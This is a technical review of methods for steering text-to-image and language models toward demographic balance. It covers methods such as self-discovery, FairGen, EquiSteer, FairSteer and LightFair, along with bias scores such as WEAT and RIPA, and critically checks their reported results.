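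6. Adjust c to reduce the squared error, then go back to step 4, for 10,000 rounds in all.

The vector they are looking for is the one with the smallest total error:

c* = argmin Σ ‖ε − ε_θ(x⁺, t, "a photo of a person", c)‖²

In this formula, ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, x⁺ is the noisy picture of a woman and t is the denoising step. The picture shows a woman, but the prompt doesn't mention it. Since c is the only thing that can change, the error falls as c comes to supply the missing information. (The paper's pseudo-code adds the gradient to c, which would make the error grow. Implementations should subtract it.)

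Self-discovery measures error in the network's noise predictions, so it selects a vector for its effect on pictures, unlike plain averaging of embedding differences.

To correct a prompt, the system picks a group at random and adds that group's vector at every denoising step, always at the same strength. The researchers learned five vectors (female, male, Black, white and Asian) from prompts about a "person" and applied them to 36 professions, with 150 images each. They labelled the images with CLIP and measured imbalance by the deviation ratio, which for two groups equals the gap between their shares. The average gap between men and women fell from 68 percentage points to 17. Random draws alone would leave a gap of about 7 points in a set of 150 images, so 17 is fairly good.

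Adding the word "successful" to the prompts barely worsened the results of self-discovery, which left a gap of 23 points. The gap under UCE, a rival method that edits the model's weights for one profession at a time, grew from 22 points to 52. With ordinary prompts, the two methods performed about equally on race. Self-discovery lowered the deviation ratio from 0.56 to 0.23, and UCE lowered it to 0.21.

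The averages cover large differences between professions. The gap fell from 92 points to 0 for doctors, but only from 100 to 62 for nurses and from 100 to 80 for construction workers. A gap of 62 points means 81% of the nurses were still women. If half of the nurses received the male vector, only about two in five of those came out as men. One fixed strength is probably too weak for the most skewed professions. Embedding Arithmetic likewise needed a longer step for nurses than for carpenters.

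### Learning from noise predictions alone

The network's noise predictions for a prompt containing "female" already contain information about how the model represents that word. Two later methods therefore train on those predictions directly, instead of first generating a thousand pictures.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FairGen*, attach a small adapter for each group to the U-Net's cross-attention layers. The method, also known as DebiasDiff, appeared at the conference ICCV in 2025. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the adapter adds a second term:

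y = Wx + (q · x) p

Here p is a learned direction, and the dot product of q and x sets how far the output moves along it. The step size therefore depends on the input, whereas self-discovery adds the same vector every time.

The training target has the same form as the guidance formula for diffusion models:

target = prediction for "CEO" + η × (prediction for "female" − prediction for "CEO")

The adapter learns to make the network's prediction for "CEO" match this target. Replacing "CEO" with an empty prompt gives one adapter for all occupations. Training each adapter takes 1,000 updates, or half an hour on one A100, a processor common in AI research.

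A distribution indicator then selects one of the adapters. The indicator is a list with one entry per group, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The system draws the position of the 1 at random from the target distribution, so if the target is 20% men and 80% women, the male adapter is active for about one picture in five. Multiplying the list by the set of adapters leaves only the selected adapter active.

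Jiang and colleagues tested 100 occupations on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 images for each. They measured fairness discrepancy, the straight-line distance between the target shares and the generated ones. For gender, it fell from 0.424 to 0.003, which means the gap between men and women shrank from 60 percentage points to 0.4. Self-discovery left a gap of 25 points in the same test. For four racial groups, the discrepancy fell from 0.384 to 0.095. With self-discovery, it was 0.150.

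The gender result is almost certainly not as good as it looks. With 100 random draws per occupation, chance alone would typically leave a gap of 8 points. The gap of 0.4 suggests that the researchers pooled all 10,000 images, which lets an excess of women in one occupation cancel an excess of men in another. A table in the paper's supplement gives a gender discrepancy of 0.041, or about 6 points. The main text sets η to 0.3, but the supplement sets it to 1. The difference matters because at η = 1 the two "CEO" terms in the target cancel, so the adapter learns to imitate the prompt "female" with no occupation.

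Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, use a similar training target but put the learned direction back into the prompt's embedding. They began with plain subtraction between two contrasting prompts. In their example pictures, adding the difference changed the intended attribute, but it also changed much of the rest of the image. So they learned a direction d through the generator instead, by minimizing this error:

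‖prediction for ("a person" + d) − guided prediction for "a male person"‖²

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding that enters the image network has 77 token positions with 768 numbers each. The researchers found that a direction of that full size, 59,136 numbers, often distorted the pictures. They therefore restricted d to one direction of 768 numbers with a separate strength for each position, which leaves 845 numbers to learn. Each group requires ten neutral prompts, such as "an image of a person", and 10 to 15 minutes on an A100.

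On the same 36 professions, the average gender gap fell from 68 points to 19, while self-discovery reduced it to 22. The advantage was larger for race, with a deviation ratio of 0.13 against 0.31 for self-discovery. In a smaller test with five professions, the gap between old and young people fell from 95 points to 14.

In this comparison, the direction in the text embedding did slightly better on gender than the one in h-space and much better on race, which complicates the case for looking inside the network. Training a direction on the generator's predictions may matter more than where the system adds it. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers were comparing their own method with a rival, and the two methods also differ in training data and number of parameters.

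Li, Chen and colleagues recommend starting to add the direction at about the 15th of 50 denoising steps. Starting before the 10th step changed the content of the pictures, and starting after the 25th had little effect because the main features were already in place.

### Reading directions in one pass

All of these methods need a training run for every group. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, read vectors from h-space without any training of their own. Raw bottleneck activations are a poor source because they are noisy and vary from one denoising step to the next. SCALEX instead uses a latent consistency model, a version of the generator that others have trained to jump from any noise level straight to the finished image. The system runs it once on a prompt and saves the activation at the bottleneck. A gender direction is then a simple subtraction:

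direction = h("a portrait of a woman") − h("a portrait of a man")

This is the same operation as subtracting "he" from "she", but applied inside the image network. It takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.3 seconds on SDXL.

The researchers mainly use the vectors to measure associations. For each profession, they compare a neutral prompt with a female and a male version of it:

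score = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity, so a positive score means the neutral prompt lies closer to the male version. Pilots scored 0.047 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 2% of the pictures from neutral pilot prompts showed women. Teachers scored very close to zero, and 58% of their pictures showed women. SCALEX can also cluster the vectors of ordinary captions without being given an attribute first.

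Each profession had ten supposedly neutral descriptions, but four of the 100 contain a gendered pronoun, such as "A lawyer reviewing documents at his desk before a trial". Two use "his" and two use "her", so they probably didn't distort the overall pattern much. They could still affect the scores of the professions they describe (lawyers, teachers and scientists).

There is much less evidence that SCALEX directions can correct pictures. The researchers show examples in which adding the woman-minus-man vector turns a king, a farmer and a scientist into women, but they don't measure how often this works. That would be worth testing, because a direction that takes seconds to compute would be far more convenient than one that takes hours.

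### Which layers to change

H-space was a convenient choice because earlier work had shown that it responds well to editing. Zaleska and colleagues searched all the layers instead. They generated about 3,000 images from neutral prompts such as "photo of a person" and saved each layer's average activation at each denoising step. A CLIP-based classifier then labelled the finished pictures. For every layer and step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. Its accuracy shows how well one can read gender, age or race from that layer. If w is the list of weights the probe has learned, the steering rule is:

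s = w / ‖w‖, and then new activation = old activation + α s

The probes were most accurate near the bottleneck, and more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. In self-attention, patches of the unfinished image take in information from one another instead of from the prompt. The researchers explain that a neutral prompt contains no gender information for cross-attention to add, while self-attention can combine separate cues in the noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into one consistent person.

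A probe can read gender accurately from a layer even if that information has no influence on the generated image, so steering is the better test. Without correction, the average gap between men and women in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was about 80 points. Steering after self-attention reduced it to 12, while steering after cross-attention in the same blocks reduced it only to 52.

FairGen's results seem to contradict this. Its adapters worked best in the cross-attention layers, where the discrepancy across combined gender and racial groups was 0.047, compared with 0.158 in the other layers. This may be because FairGen trains its adapters to imitate the effect of the word "female", and words enter the network through cross-attention. When Zaleska and colleagues retrained layers instead of steering them, cross-attention did better for age and race, although neither choice helped much. The best layers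 to change seem to depend on the method used to change them.

Their final method, ICM, steers two to four self-attention layers and starts after the 15th step, once the probes are reliable. Fairness discrepancy fell from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race. The researchers cite an earlier study's figures for self-discovery, which did worse than ICM on gender but better on age (0.052) and race (0.175). However, ICM's pictures stayed closer to the originals for all three attributes.

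The researchers also argue that a network uses one mechanism to fill in an unstated gender and another to follow the word "man" or "woman". A probe could tell activations from neutral prompts apart from those from explicit prompts with 62% accuracy for men and 71% for women, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of prompt made little difference to how well the directions corrected gender bias. Directions trained on explicit prompts left a gender discrepancy of 0.087, while those trained on neutral prompts left 0.089 and altered the pictures less. The 0.087 matches the method's main published result for gender, so that result appears to come from explicit prompts.

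Searching layer by layer has become more important with newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. These use transformers, which have no bottleneck, so Self-discovery and SCALEX can't be applied to them in their original form. Zaleska and colleagues raised the share of women from 61% to 98% by steering ten layers of FLUX toward women, and the share of men from 39% to 95% by steering toward men. Gaintseva and colleagues, who combine cross-attention directions with a gate, also report results on SANA, another transformer.

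To find the important layers in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues ran two prompts from the same starting noise, replaced one layer's output in the first run with that layer's output from the second, and measured how closely the resulting image resembled the second one. A few layers had most of the influence. The early ones shaped the structure of the image, the middle ones brought in stereotyped concepts from the text, and the late ones spread those concepts across the image. FairFlow adds its learned directions only at these influential layers.

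### What "a few examples" means

Embedding Arithmetic needs only ten professions, each with and without one extra word. The methods in this section often need even less input from the user, but most of them have the generator produce far more material.

| Method | The user supplies | The generator supplies | Reported time | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-discovery | One pair of prompts per group | 1,000 images per group | 3.1 hours | 68 → 17 |
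| FairGen | One word per group and an occupation or empty prompt | Noise predictions for 1,000 updates | 1 hour | 60 → 0.4 |
| Safe-region method | One target phrase and ten neutral prompts per group | Noise predictions at every denoising step | 10–15 minutes | 68 → 19 |
| SCALEX | One prompt per group | One activation per prompt | 1–6 seconds per prompt | No count |
| ICM | A list of prompts and a classifier | About 3,000 images | 14 minutes for the probes, on 288 processor cores | 80 → 12 |

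The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different models, prompts and classifiers. For example, the gender gap for self-discovery was 17 points in the original paper, 22 and 25 in two later papers that tested it as a competing method, and about 43 in the figures that Zaleska and colleagues cite. The time listed for self-discovery also comes from a competing paper, by Jiang and colleagues.

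A thousand generated images are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent examples. They all come from one model, and if that model tends to depict "a woman" at a certain age or in a certain style of dress, the learned vector can include those traits too. More images don't solve this problem. Li, Shen and colleagues found that results depended little on the number of images once they had about 200. Real photographs can introduce similar errors. When the researchers trained vectors on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the vectors also picked up the centered position of the faces.

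Neutral prompts have the opposite problem, because a badly skewed model may never produce images of the group that the probe needs to be trained on. Zaleska and colleagues had this problem with age, since "a person" produced too few old people. They added prompts such as "a person with gray hair", but this meant choosing example words after all, and gray hair is only a rough substitute for age.

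## Using similarity to decide which attribute is skewed

A system that has a direction for each attribute can score any prompt against all of them. It could then correct whichever attribute scores highest, and nobody would have to decide in advance that nurses need a gender correction. But the highest-scoring attribute isn't reliably the most skewed, because scores for gender, ethnicity and age are on different scales. A prompt can also score high on an attribute because it states that attribute outright, or because nearly every prompt scores high on that attribute.

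### Three related scores

For a prompt with embedding w and an attribute direction g, the simplest score is the signed length of the projection, w · g. Dividing it by ‖w‖ gives the cosine similarity.

Another score works directly from the example words. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced it in 2017 as part of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares w with each word in two sets, A and B, and subtracts one average cosine from the other:

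s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.50 and 0.40 with "woman" and "she", and 0.30 and 0.20 with "man" and "he", its score is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20.

The full test compares two groups of target words, such as science words and art words. It subtracts their average scores and divides by the standard deviation over all the words, which gives an effect size between −2 and 2. It then reshuffles the words between the groups to see how often chance produces a larger difference. The test doesn't help with a single prompt. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that the effect size is always exactly 2 or −2 when each group has only one word. A system that judges prompts one at a time therefore has to use s.

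The score s turns out to be a rescaled cosine. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, rewrite it as:

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

Here â is the average embedding of the words in A after each embedding is scaled to length one, and b̂ is the same average for B. The vector â − b̂ is therefore the difference in means of the rescaled embeddings. Its length is the same for every w, so it doesn't affect how prompts rank on one attribute, but it does set the highest score any prompt can get.

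Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a third score, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the projection w · b, where b is the first principal component of the differences between paired words. With a single pair, b is just their difference scaled to length one. For word2vec embeddings, under idealized conditions, RIPA is proportional to

log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

This compares how often w appears near x, such as "woman", with how often it appears near y, such as "man". RIPA can therefore separate what the text contains from what the embedding adds. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia greatly strengthened the female association of "nurse". The text alone implied a score of −0.190, where negative means female, but the actual score was −1.047. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average distance from zero was about the same in the embedding (0.119) as in the text (0.125).

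RIPA also avoids a flaw in WEAT. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's embedding depends on how common the word is. Suppose w has length 1 and a dot product of 0.6 with both "woman" and "man", whose embeddings have lengths 2 and 3. The cosines are 0.3 and 0.2, so WEAT gives w a female lean of 0.1, while RIPA gives 0. The problem is small for "woman" and "man", which are about equally common, but could be larger for attributes whose example words differ more in frequency.

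RIPA needs example words in pairs, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out, so it doesn't suit first names. It has no significance test, because embeddings alone don't show how many times two words occurred together. Its link to word counts holds only for embeddings like word2vec and GloVe, so in CLIP it is just a projection.

### Searching a vocabulary from a few examples

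Any of these scores can also find loaded words that nobody has listed. Liang, Wu and colleagues did this for GPT-2, an early language model, in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021). They started with a few pairs such as "he" and "she" for gender, and with "jew", "christian" and "muslim" for religion. They extracted the main directions from the differences between the words' GloVe embeddings, then projected every word the model might generate onto those directions.

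The words with the largest projections included "captain", "war" and "football" for men, "midwife", "diva" and "supermodel" for women, and "terrorists", "murder" and "fear" for Islam. Five people judged the top 100 words for each group, and rated 32% of the words for Islam as severely negative. Other words on that list, such as "afghanistan" and "civilians", are not insults and may reflect what news reports cover. The list for men also contains "king" and "sir", which are male by definition. Projection finds candidates quickly, but a person still has to separate stereotypes from words that are linked to a group by definition.

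Liang and colleagues also used the projections to set the strength of a correction at each step of writing a sentence:

α = Σ p(w) q(w) / Σ p(w)

The sums run over likely next words that are also on the loaded list. p(w) is the word's probability and q(w) is its projection, scaled between 0 and 1. If two such words have probabilities of 30% and 10% and projections of 0.8 and 0.4, α is (0.24 + 0.04) / 0.40 = 0.7. The model then draws its next word from a mixture of 70% corrected and 30% original probabilities.

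The researchers wanted α to be large when many of the likely words are loaded. But the formula divides by the total probability of the loaded words, so it measures only how loaded they are on average. If the only loaded word had a probability of 1% and a projection of 0.9, α would still be 0.9.

On a test of religious stereotypes where 50 means no preference, GPT-2's score fell from 58.0 to between 50.0 and 54.6, depending on how the correction was trained, with little loss of language quality. Human raters noticed a much smaller change, and their average fairness rating rose from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5. The researchers warn that their definitions of bias reflect one perception, which may not apply to other cultures or periods.

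### Ranking fifty attributes for one prompt

A search can also start from one prompt and rank many attributes. *Latent Directions* (López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues, 2024) presents an audit tool that compares a prompt with 50 attributes by cosine similarity and lists the top 15 for each of CLIP's text and vision encoders. Next to these lists, the tool shows the objects a second model recognizes in 100 generated pictures, and the apparent gender and race of the people in them.

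According to the project page for *Latent Directions* (2024), the theory behind the tool is that a higher cosine makes an attribute more likely to appear in the pictures. The page recommends investigating cases where the cosine and the pictures don't match. The theory needs its own evidence, and *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) criticizes a similar step, in which researchers went from using WEAT as an indicator of bias to using it as a predictor.

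The tool's main example is the prompt "A wealthy African man and his house". The prompt's embedding had its highest cosines with attributes such as "poverty-stricken" and "underprivileged". Without correction, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mud huts, which fits these cosines quite well. The example's pictures, which came from a corrected system, showed men in suits in front of their houses. The correction changes only the starting noise, so the embedding and its cosines stayed the same.

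A high cosine with "poverty-stricken" is still weak evidence of a stereotype. Both phrases are about money, and embeddings often place opposites close together because they occur in similar contexts. The tool compares the prompt with each attribute separately, so the shared topic raises the score. Subtracting the embedding of "wealthy" from that of "poverty-stricken" before the comparison would remove much of this effect. The ranking also lists a top 15 for every prompt, even those with no unusual associations.

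### Why raw scores for different attributes can't be compared

In an invented space with three coordinates, "nurse" is at (0.6, 1, 0.8), the gender direction is (1, 0, 0) and the age direction is (0, 0, 1). The embedding has a length of √2, or about 1.41, so its cosine is 0.6 / 1.41 = 0.42 with gender and 0.8 / 1.41 = 0.57 with age. Judged by the raw scores, age is the bigger problem. The scores of other occupations reverse this conclusion:

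| | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine for "nurse" | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Average for other occupations | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation for other occupations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standardized score for "nurse" | 4.2 | 0.7 |

The last row comes from a standard formula:

standardized score = (score − average for other occupations) / standard deviation

Nearly every occupation in this example has an age score of about 0.50, perhaps because occupations imply adults and some of the example words refer to children. "Nurse" has a typical age score but a very unusual gender score.

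A word's similarities to different directions aren't necessarily comparable just because they have the same maximum. In the nurse example, both cosines have a maximum of 1, but 0.50 is a typical value for age and an extreme one for gender. The same problem applies to RIPA, although Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that one can compare a word's RIPA values on several directions because they all have the same maximum, the length of the word's embedding.

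Real embeddings can produce such differences in several ways. An attribute direction doesn't specify a neutral point, so the typical score need not be zero. Prompts of all kinds vary widely along some directions, so large scores are common there. A direction estimated from poor examples is partly noise, which tends to lower its cosines with prompts that carry the attribute. A system that keeps the highest score among five ethnic groups also gives ethnicity five chances to produce a large score, compared with one for a single male–female direction.

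Another problem with WEAT scores is that their maximum varies. Schröder and colleagues calculated it for ten language models using the same 25 gender pairs, and report values from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure can't be right under their definition, because two averages of unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. They may not have rescaled the vectors to unit length, in which case the other values are also doubtful. Their proof that the maximum varies doesn't depend on these measurements, and it applies equally to two attributes in one model.

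Comparing raw projections can work in a narrower task. Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to remove gender from words like "doctor" but keep it in words like "king". They made one direction from pairs such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". Their rule removes gender from a word only if its projection on the second direction is larger in absolute value than its projection on the first. This kept 94.9% of the appropriate, strongly gendered analogies, such as king and queen, and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The word list of Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. Both directions in this rule concern gender, and the researchers checked the result against known analogies. A comparison between gender and age has no ready-made check of this kind.

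Standardizing hides any skew that all the reference prompts share. Gaintseva and colleagues found a clear example in SANA, a recent image generator. Before correction, a classifier labelled at least 87% of its chief executives, doctors, pilots, teachers and nurses as middle-aged, and almost none as elderly. If these occupations also have similar age scores, a chief executive would look normal next to the others. A standardized score finds prompts that are unusual for the model, which may not be the ones that miss a target distribution. Finding a shared skew requires counting groups in generated pictures, or calibrating the score on prompts whose pictures are known to be balanced.

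A small reference set also makes the scores less certain. If the standard deviation of 0.10 came from only 20 occupations, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.08 and 0.15, and the gender score of 4.2 could be as low as 2.9.

### False alarms

Testing more attributes makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a system flags an attribute when its standardized score is so extreme that only 5% of unskewed prompts would reach it. For ten independent attributes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 attributes, as in the audit tool, it would be 92%.

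A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With ten attributes, each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the attributes are related. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this raises the threshold from about 2.0 to 2.8 standard deviations. The nurse's gender score of 4.2 is above both thresholds, and the age score of 0.7 is below both.

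Testing more prompts also produces more false alarms. Checking 146 occupations for ten attributes takes 1,460 tests, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 73 if nothing were skewed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real skews, so the right threshold depends on how much harm an unnecessary correction does.

### EquiSteer: a gate for prompts that state an attribute

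EquiSteer, published in July 2026, has a gate that uses similarity to check whether a prompt already specifies a given attribute, such as gender. This is simpler than choosing among attributes, because someone names the attribute in advance. "A photo of a male nurse" should produce a man, so the system should leave that prompt alone.

Gaintseva and colleagues compute the directions from the outputs of the image generator's cross-attention layers. For gender, they combine nine matched subjects, such as "a boy" and "a girl" or "two men" and "two women", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach", "playing guitar" and "with kittens". They use the resulting 126 prompt pairs to compute a vector for every layer and every denoising step. For ethnicity and age, they use 210 pairs per group, each comparing a prompt that names the group with the same prompt without it.

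When a user enters a prompt, the system works as follows:

1. At the first denoising step, in one chosen layer, take the dot product of each patch's activation with each group's vector. The highest value over all patches is the prompt's score for that group.
2. If any score is above that group's threshold, generate the picture normally.
3. Otherwise, pick a group at random, with equal chances.
4. In every layer and at every step, subtract the parts of the activation that lie along any group's vector.
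5. Add the chosen group's vector at a calibrated strength, then rescale the activation to its original length.

The threshold in step 2 is the midpoint between two averages:

threshold = (average score when the prompt states the group + average score when it doesn't) / 2

For gender, the averages come from ten pictures per prompt. The prompts are "a photo of a cleaner" and "a photo of a counselor", each with and without "male" or "female". Averages of 10 and 4 would give a threshold of 7. Each group has its own threshold, so the system never has to compare a raw gender score with a raw age score.

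Step 4 removes signals that are already present, because adding "male" to an activation that leans female can produce a face with mixed features. Step 5 sets the strength to the average score of prompts that name the group, measured at the same layer and generation step, so the added signal is about as strong as an explicit request. It may be somewhat stronger, because the score comes from the picture's highest-scoring patch while the system adds the vector to every patch.

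### How well EquiSteer works

The researchers tested gender with eight professions and 1,000 pictures of each. Averaged over the professions, the gap between the shares of men and women fell from 81 percentage points to 10 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 76 to 15 on SDXL, and from 95 to 19 on SANA. They say the gap also shrank on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but their table of averages leaves that model out. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of men among nurses rose from under 1% to 43%, while self-discovery left it under 1%. Measures of picture quality and fit to the prompt barely changed.

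With the gate, about 99% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed the gender stated in the prompt. With steps 4 and 5 but no gate, only 73% of prompts for a man produced a picture of a man. The figure for Self-discovery was 65%.

Adding the gate also appeared to narrow the gap for neutral prompts from 19 points to 10. This is puzzling because a gate can only cancel corrections, so it shouldn't improve the balance. The version without a gate seems to have had fewer pictures, and smaller samples make gaps look larger by chance, which may explain part of the difference.

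Other figures in the same paper are harder to reconcile. In a test of different thresholds, the default setting left a gap of 51 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, five times the gap in the main results. For SDXL, the gap after correction is 15 points in the main results, 24 in the threshold test, 48 in a check of the classifier, and only 2 when the system corrects gender, race, age and body type together. With 100 pictures per profession, this range is too wide to be due to chance. EquiSteer clearly reduces gender skew, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

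The method also reduced skew in race and age. On SDXL, each racial group's share was an average of 17 percentage points away from 20% before the change and 4 points away after it. The equivalent figure for three age groups fell from 28 to 12. These counts came from CLIP, which classifies race poorly. CLIP agreed with GPT-4o on only 26% of the SDXL pictures that GPT-4o labelled as white people. Two human annotators confirmed the improvement on a small sample, where the share of white people fell from 68% to 16%.

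The threshold test in the table shows the gate's trade-off by scaling every threshold with a multiplier. At zero, the system corrects nothing, and higher values let it correct more prompts.

| Multiplier | SD 1.5: gender gap, in points | SD 1.5: male / female requests kept | SANA: gender gap, in points | SANA: male / female requests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 99% / 99% | 93 | 100% / 100% |
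| 0.5 | 76 | 99% / 99% | 93 | 100% / 100% |
| 1 (default) | 51 | 99% / 99% | 31 | 100% / 100% |
| 1.5 | 26 | 99% / 93% | 14 | 100% / 90% |
| 2 | 23 | 96% / 88% | 13 | 56% / 59% |

Doubling the thresholds on SANA makes the gate nearly useless, and the system overrides more than 40% of explicit requests. On SDXL, the same change cuts the gap from 24 points to 12 and still preserves at least 98% of requests.

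Longer prompts raise the scores even if they don't mention gender, because more words overlap slightly with the gender direction. The gate then blocks corrections that it should allow, so the scores need calibrating for prompt length even within a single attribute. Gaintseva and colleagues recommend a multiplier of about 1.5 for SANA and 2 for SDXL for long prompts.

### Stating an attribute is different from being skewed

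EquiSteer leaves high-scoring prompts unchanged, while a skew detector would flag them for correction. A neutral prompt with a strong stereotype may score high enough to be treated as an explicit request. For example, the gate could treat "a nurse" like "a female nurse" and skip one of the prompts that most need correcting. The researchers acknowledge that the gate sometimes suppresses corrections for neutral prompts, but they don't report whether the most stereotyped ones are affected most.

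In a further test of explicit wording, the gate separated "a man" from prompts such as "a muslim man", "a disabled man" and "a man wearing a turban" without error. The test covered seven attributes on two models, with 20 pictures per prompt. It shows that the generator's activations reflect these words, but not whether "a photo of a doctor" leads to too few Muslim or disabled doctors.

Because EquiSteer doesn't test for skew, it also corrects neutral prompts that are already balanced. A fair random draw should keep them balanced, but the correction can skew them if one group's vector is more effective than the other's. When the researchers tried eyeglasses as an additional attribute, correction raised the share of SANA's doctors wearing them from 52% to 90%, and the share of chief executives from 45% to 87%. With a test for skew, EquiSteer would not have corrected either prompt.

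The gate also makes one decision for the whole picture, so in "a female doctor and a nurse", the doctor's stated gender can prevent any correction for the nurse. On SANA, prompts with two professions had the smallest improvement of any prompt type, with the gap falling from 59 points to 31.

### FairSteer: a gate that looks for biased answers

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a gate for language models that comes closer to detecting bias. Their examples come from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a meeting between a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old and asks who forgot about it. Nothing in the text indicates who forgot, so the right answer is "Not enough information", and choosing the 58-year-old counts as biased.

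The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activation a at the prompt's last token, just before the model answers:

ŷ = σ(w · a + b)

Here, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 predicts an unbiased answer. The system adds a steering vector to the activation only if ŷ is below 0.5. The classifier was over 90% accurate in the middle layers of the six models tested.

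The steering vector is the average difference in activations over 110 pairs of prompts, ten for each of BBQ's 11 categories. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one gives a biased answer and the other an unbiased one. As printed, the formula subtracts the unbiased activation from the biased one, so adding the vector would increase the bias. An implementation needs to reverse the subtraction to reduce bias.

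FairSteer raised accuracy on BBQ for all six models, for example from 49% to 74% on Llama-2 13B and from 71% to 90% on Llama-3 8B. These gains are probably overstated, because the classifier's data included all 58,492 questions used in the test, four-fifths of them for training. On UNQOVER, a fairer test because its questions are separate, FairSteer raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy from 21% to 58%, but a rival method that adds instructions to the prompt reached nearly 100%. On a third test, which measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence, FairSteer lowered the rate by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

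FairSteer's classifier learns from the model's biased and unbiased answers, so its gate is much more closely tied to bias in the output than EquiSteer's is. But FairSteer uses one classifier and one steering vector for age, gender, religion and all the other categories, and it doesn't identify which category triggered the correction. That works for these questions because "Not enough information" is often the right answer whatever the stereotype. An image generator has no equivalent answer because it has to draw a particular person, so the system needs to know which attribute to change and which group to choose.

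## Whether the score predicts what the model generates

Using similarity to detect skew relies on prompts whose embeddings lie nearer to "male" yielding more pictures of men. The sign of the score should match the majority gender, and a larger score should go with a larger majority. *LightFair* reports the most direct test on an image model, which mostly concerns the size of the majority.

### Eighty occupations

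For each of 80 occupations, the researchers took the CLIP embedding of a neutral prompt and measured its cosine distance from two reference points. One was the average embedding of pictures generated from a prompt such as "male doctor", and the other was the same for "female doctor". The score is the difference:

gap = | distance to male pictures − distance to female pictures |

They then generated 500 pictures per occupation from the neutral prompt and compared the shares of men and women. Larger gaps went with stronger skew. They call this a "clear trend" but show it only as a plot, without a correlation coefficient, so its strength is unknown.

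The absolute value also discards the direction. A prompt that lay closer to the female pictures but produced only men would still fit the trend. The researchers give only two examples of direction, "CEO" and "Nurse", and both lean the expected way.

LightFair's reference pictures were a good choice because they share the occupation, so the effect of clothing such as white coats should largely cancel out. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) compared videos of doctors with videos of men and women and found almost no gender association (an effect size of −0.04). When the reference videos showed male and female doctors instead, the effect size was above 0.8, because clothing had hidden the association in the first comparison.

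LightFair's test of six occupations found a larger gap after the image network had run, but this is weak evidence that the network amplifies the text encoder's skew. The test compares distances between texts with distances between pictures, which aren't necessarily on the same scale. Also, if 95% of the pictures from a neutral prompt show men, their average will be close to the average of the male pictures, so the picture gap is largely another measure of the output skew. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) warns that "amplification" is only meaningful relative to a baseline. It cites a study in which much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification disappeared once the researchers allowed for the difference between detailed training captions and short test prompts.

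LightFair's correction gives better evidence that the encoder matters. It retrains the text encoder to make the neutral prompt equally distant from the male and female pictures. The gap between the shares of men and women fell from 73 percentage points to 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 85 to 33 on version 2.1. With 100 pictures per prompt, chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points. The rest of the remaining gap could come from the image network or from distances that the training didn't fully equalize. The original encoder still guides the first quarter of the denoising, which may also preserve some of the skew.

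### What the theorem assumes

The LightFair researchers offer a theorem that groups appear equally often exactly when they are equally distant from the prompt. It relies on this formula:

P(group i | prompt) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2ρ²) / Σ exp(−dₖ² / 2ρ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the prompt and group i, and ρ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If dᵢ² / 2ρ² is 1 for men and 3 for women, the formula gives 88% men. Groups at equal distances get equal probabilities.

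The formula is an assumption, though. It comes from stochastic neighbor embedding, a technique for visualizing high-dimensional data, and nothing in it represents the image network. The theorem shows what would follow if a generator behaved according to the formula, but can't establish that generators behave this way.

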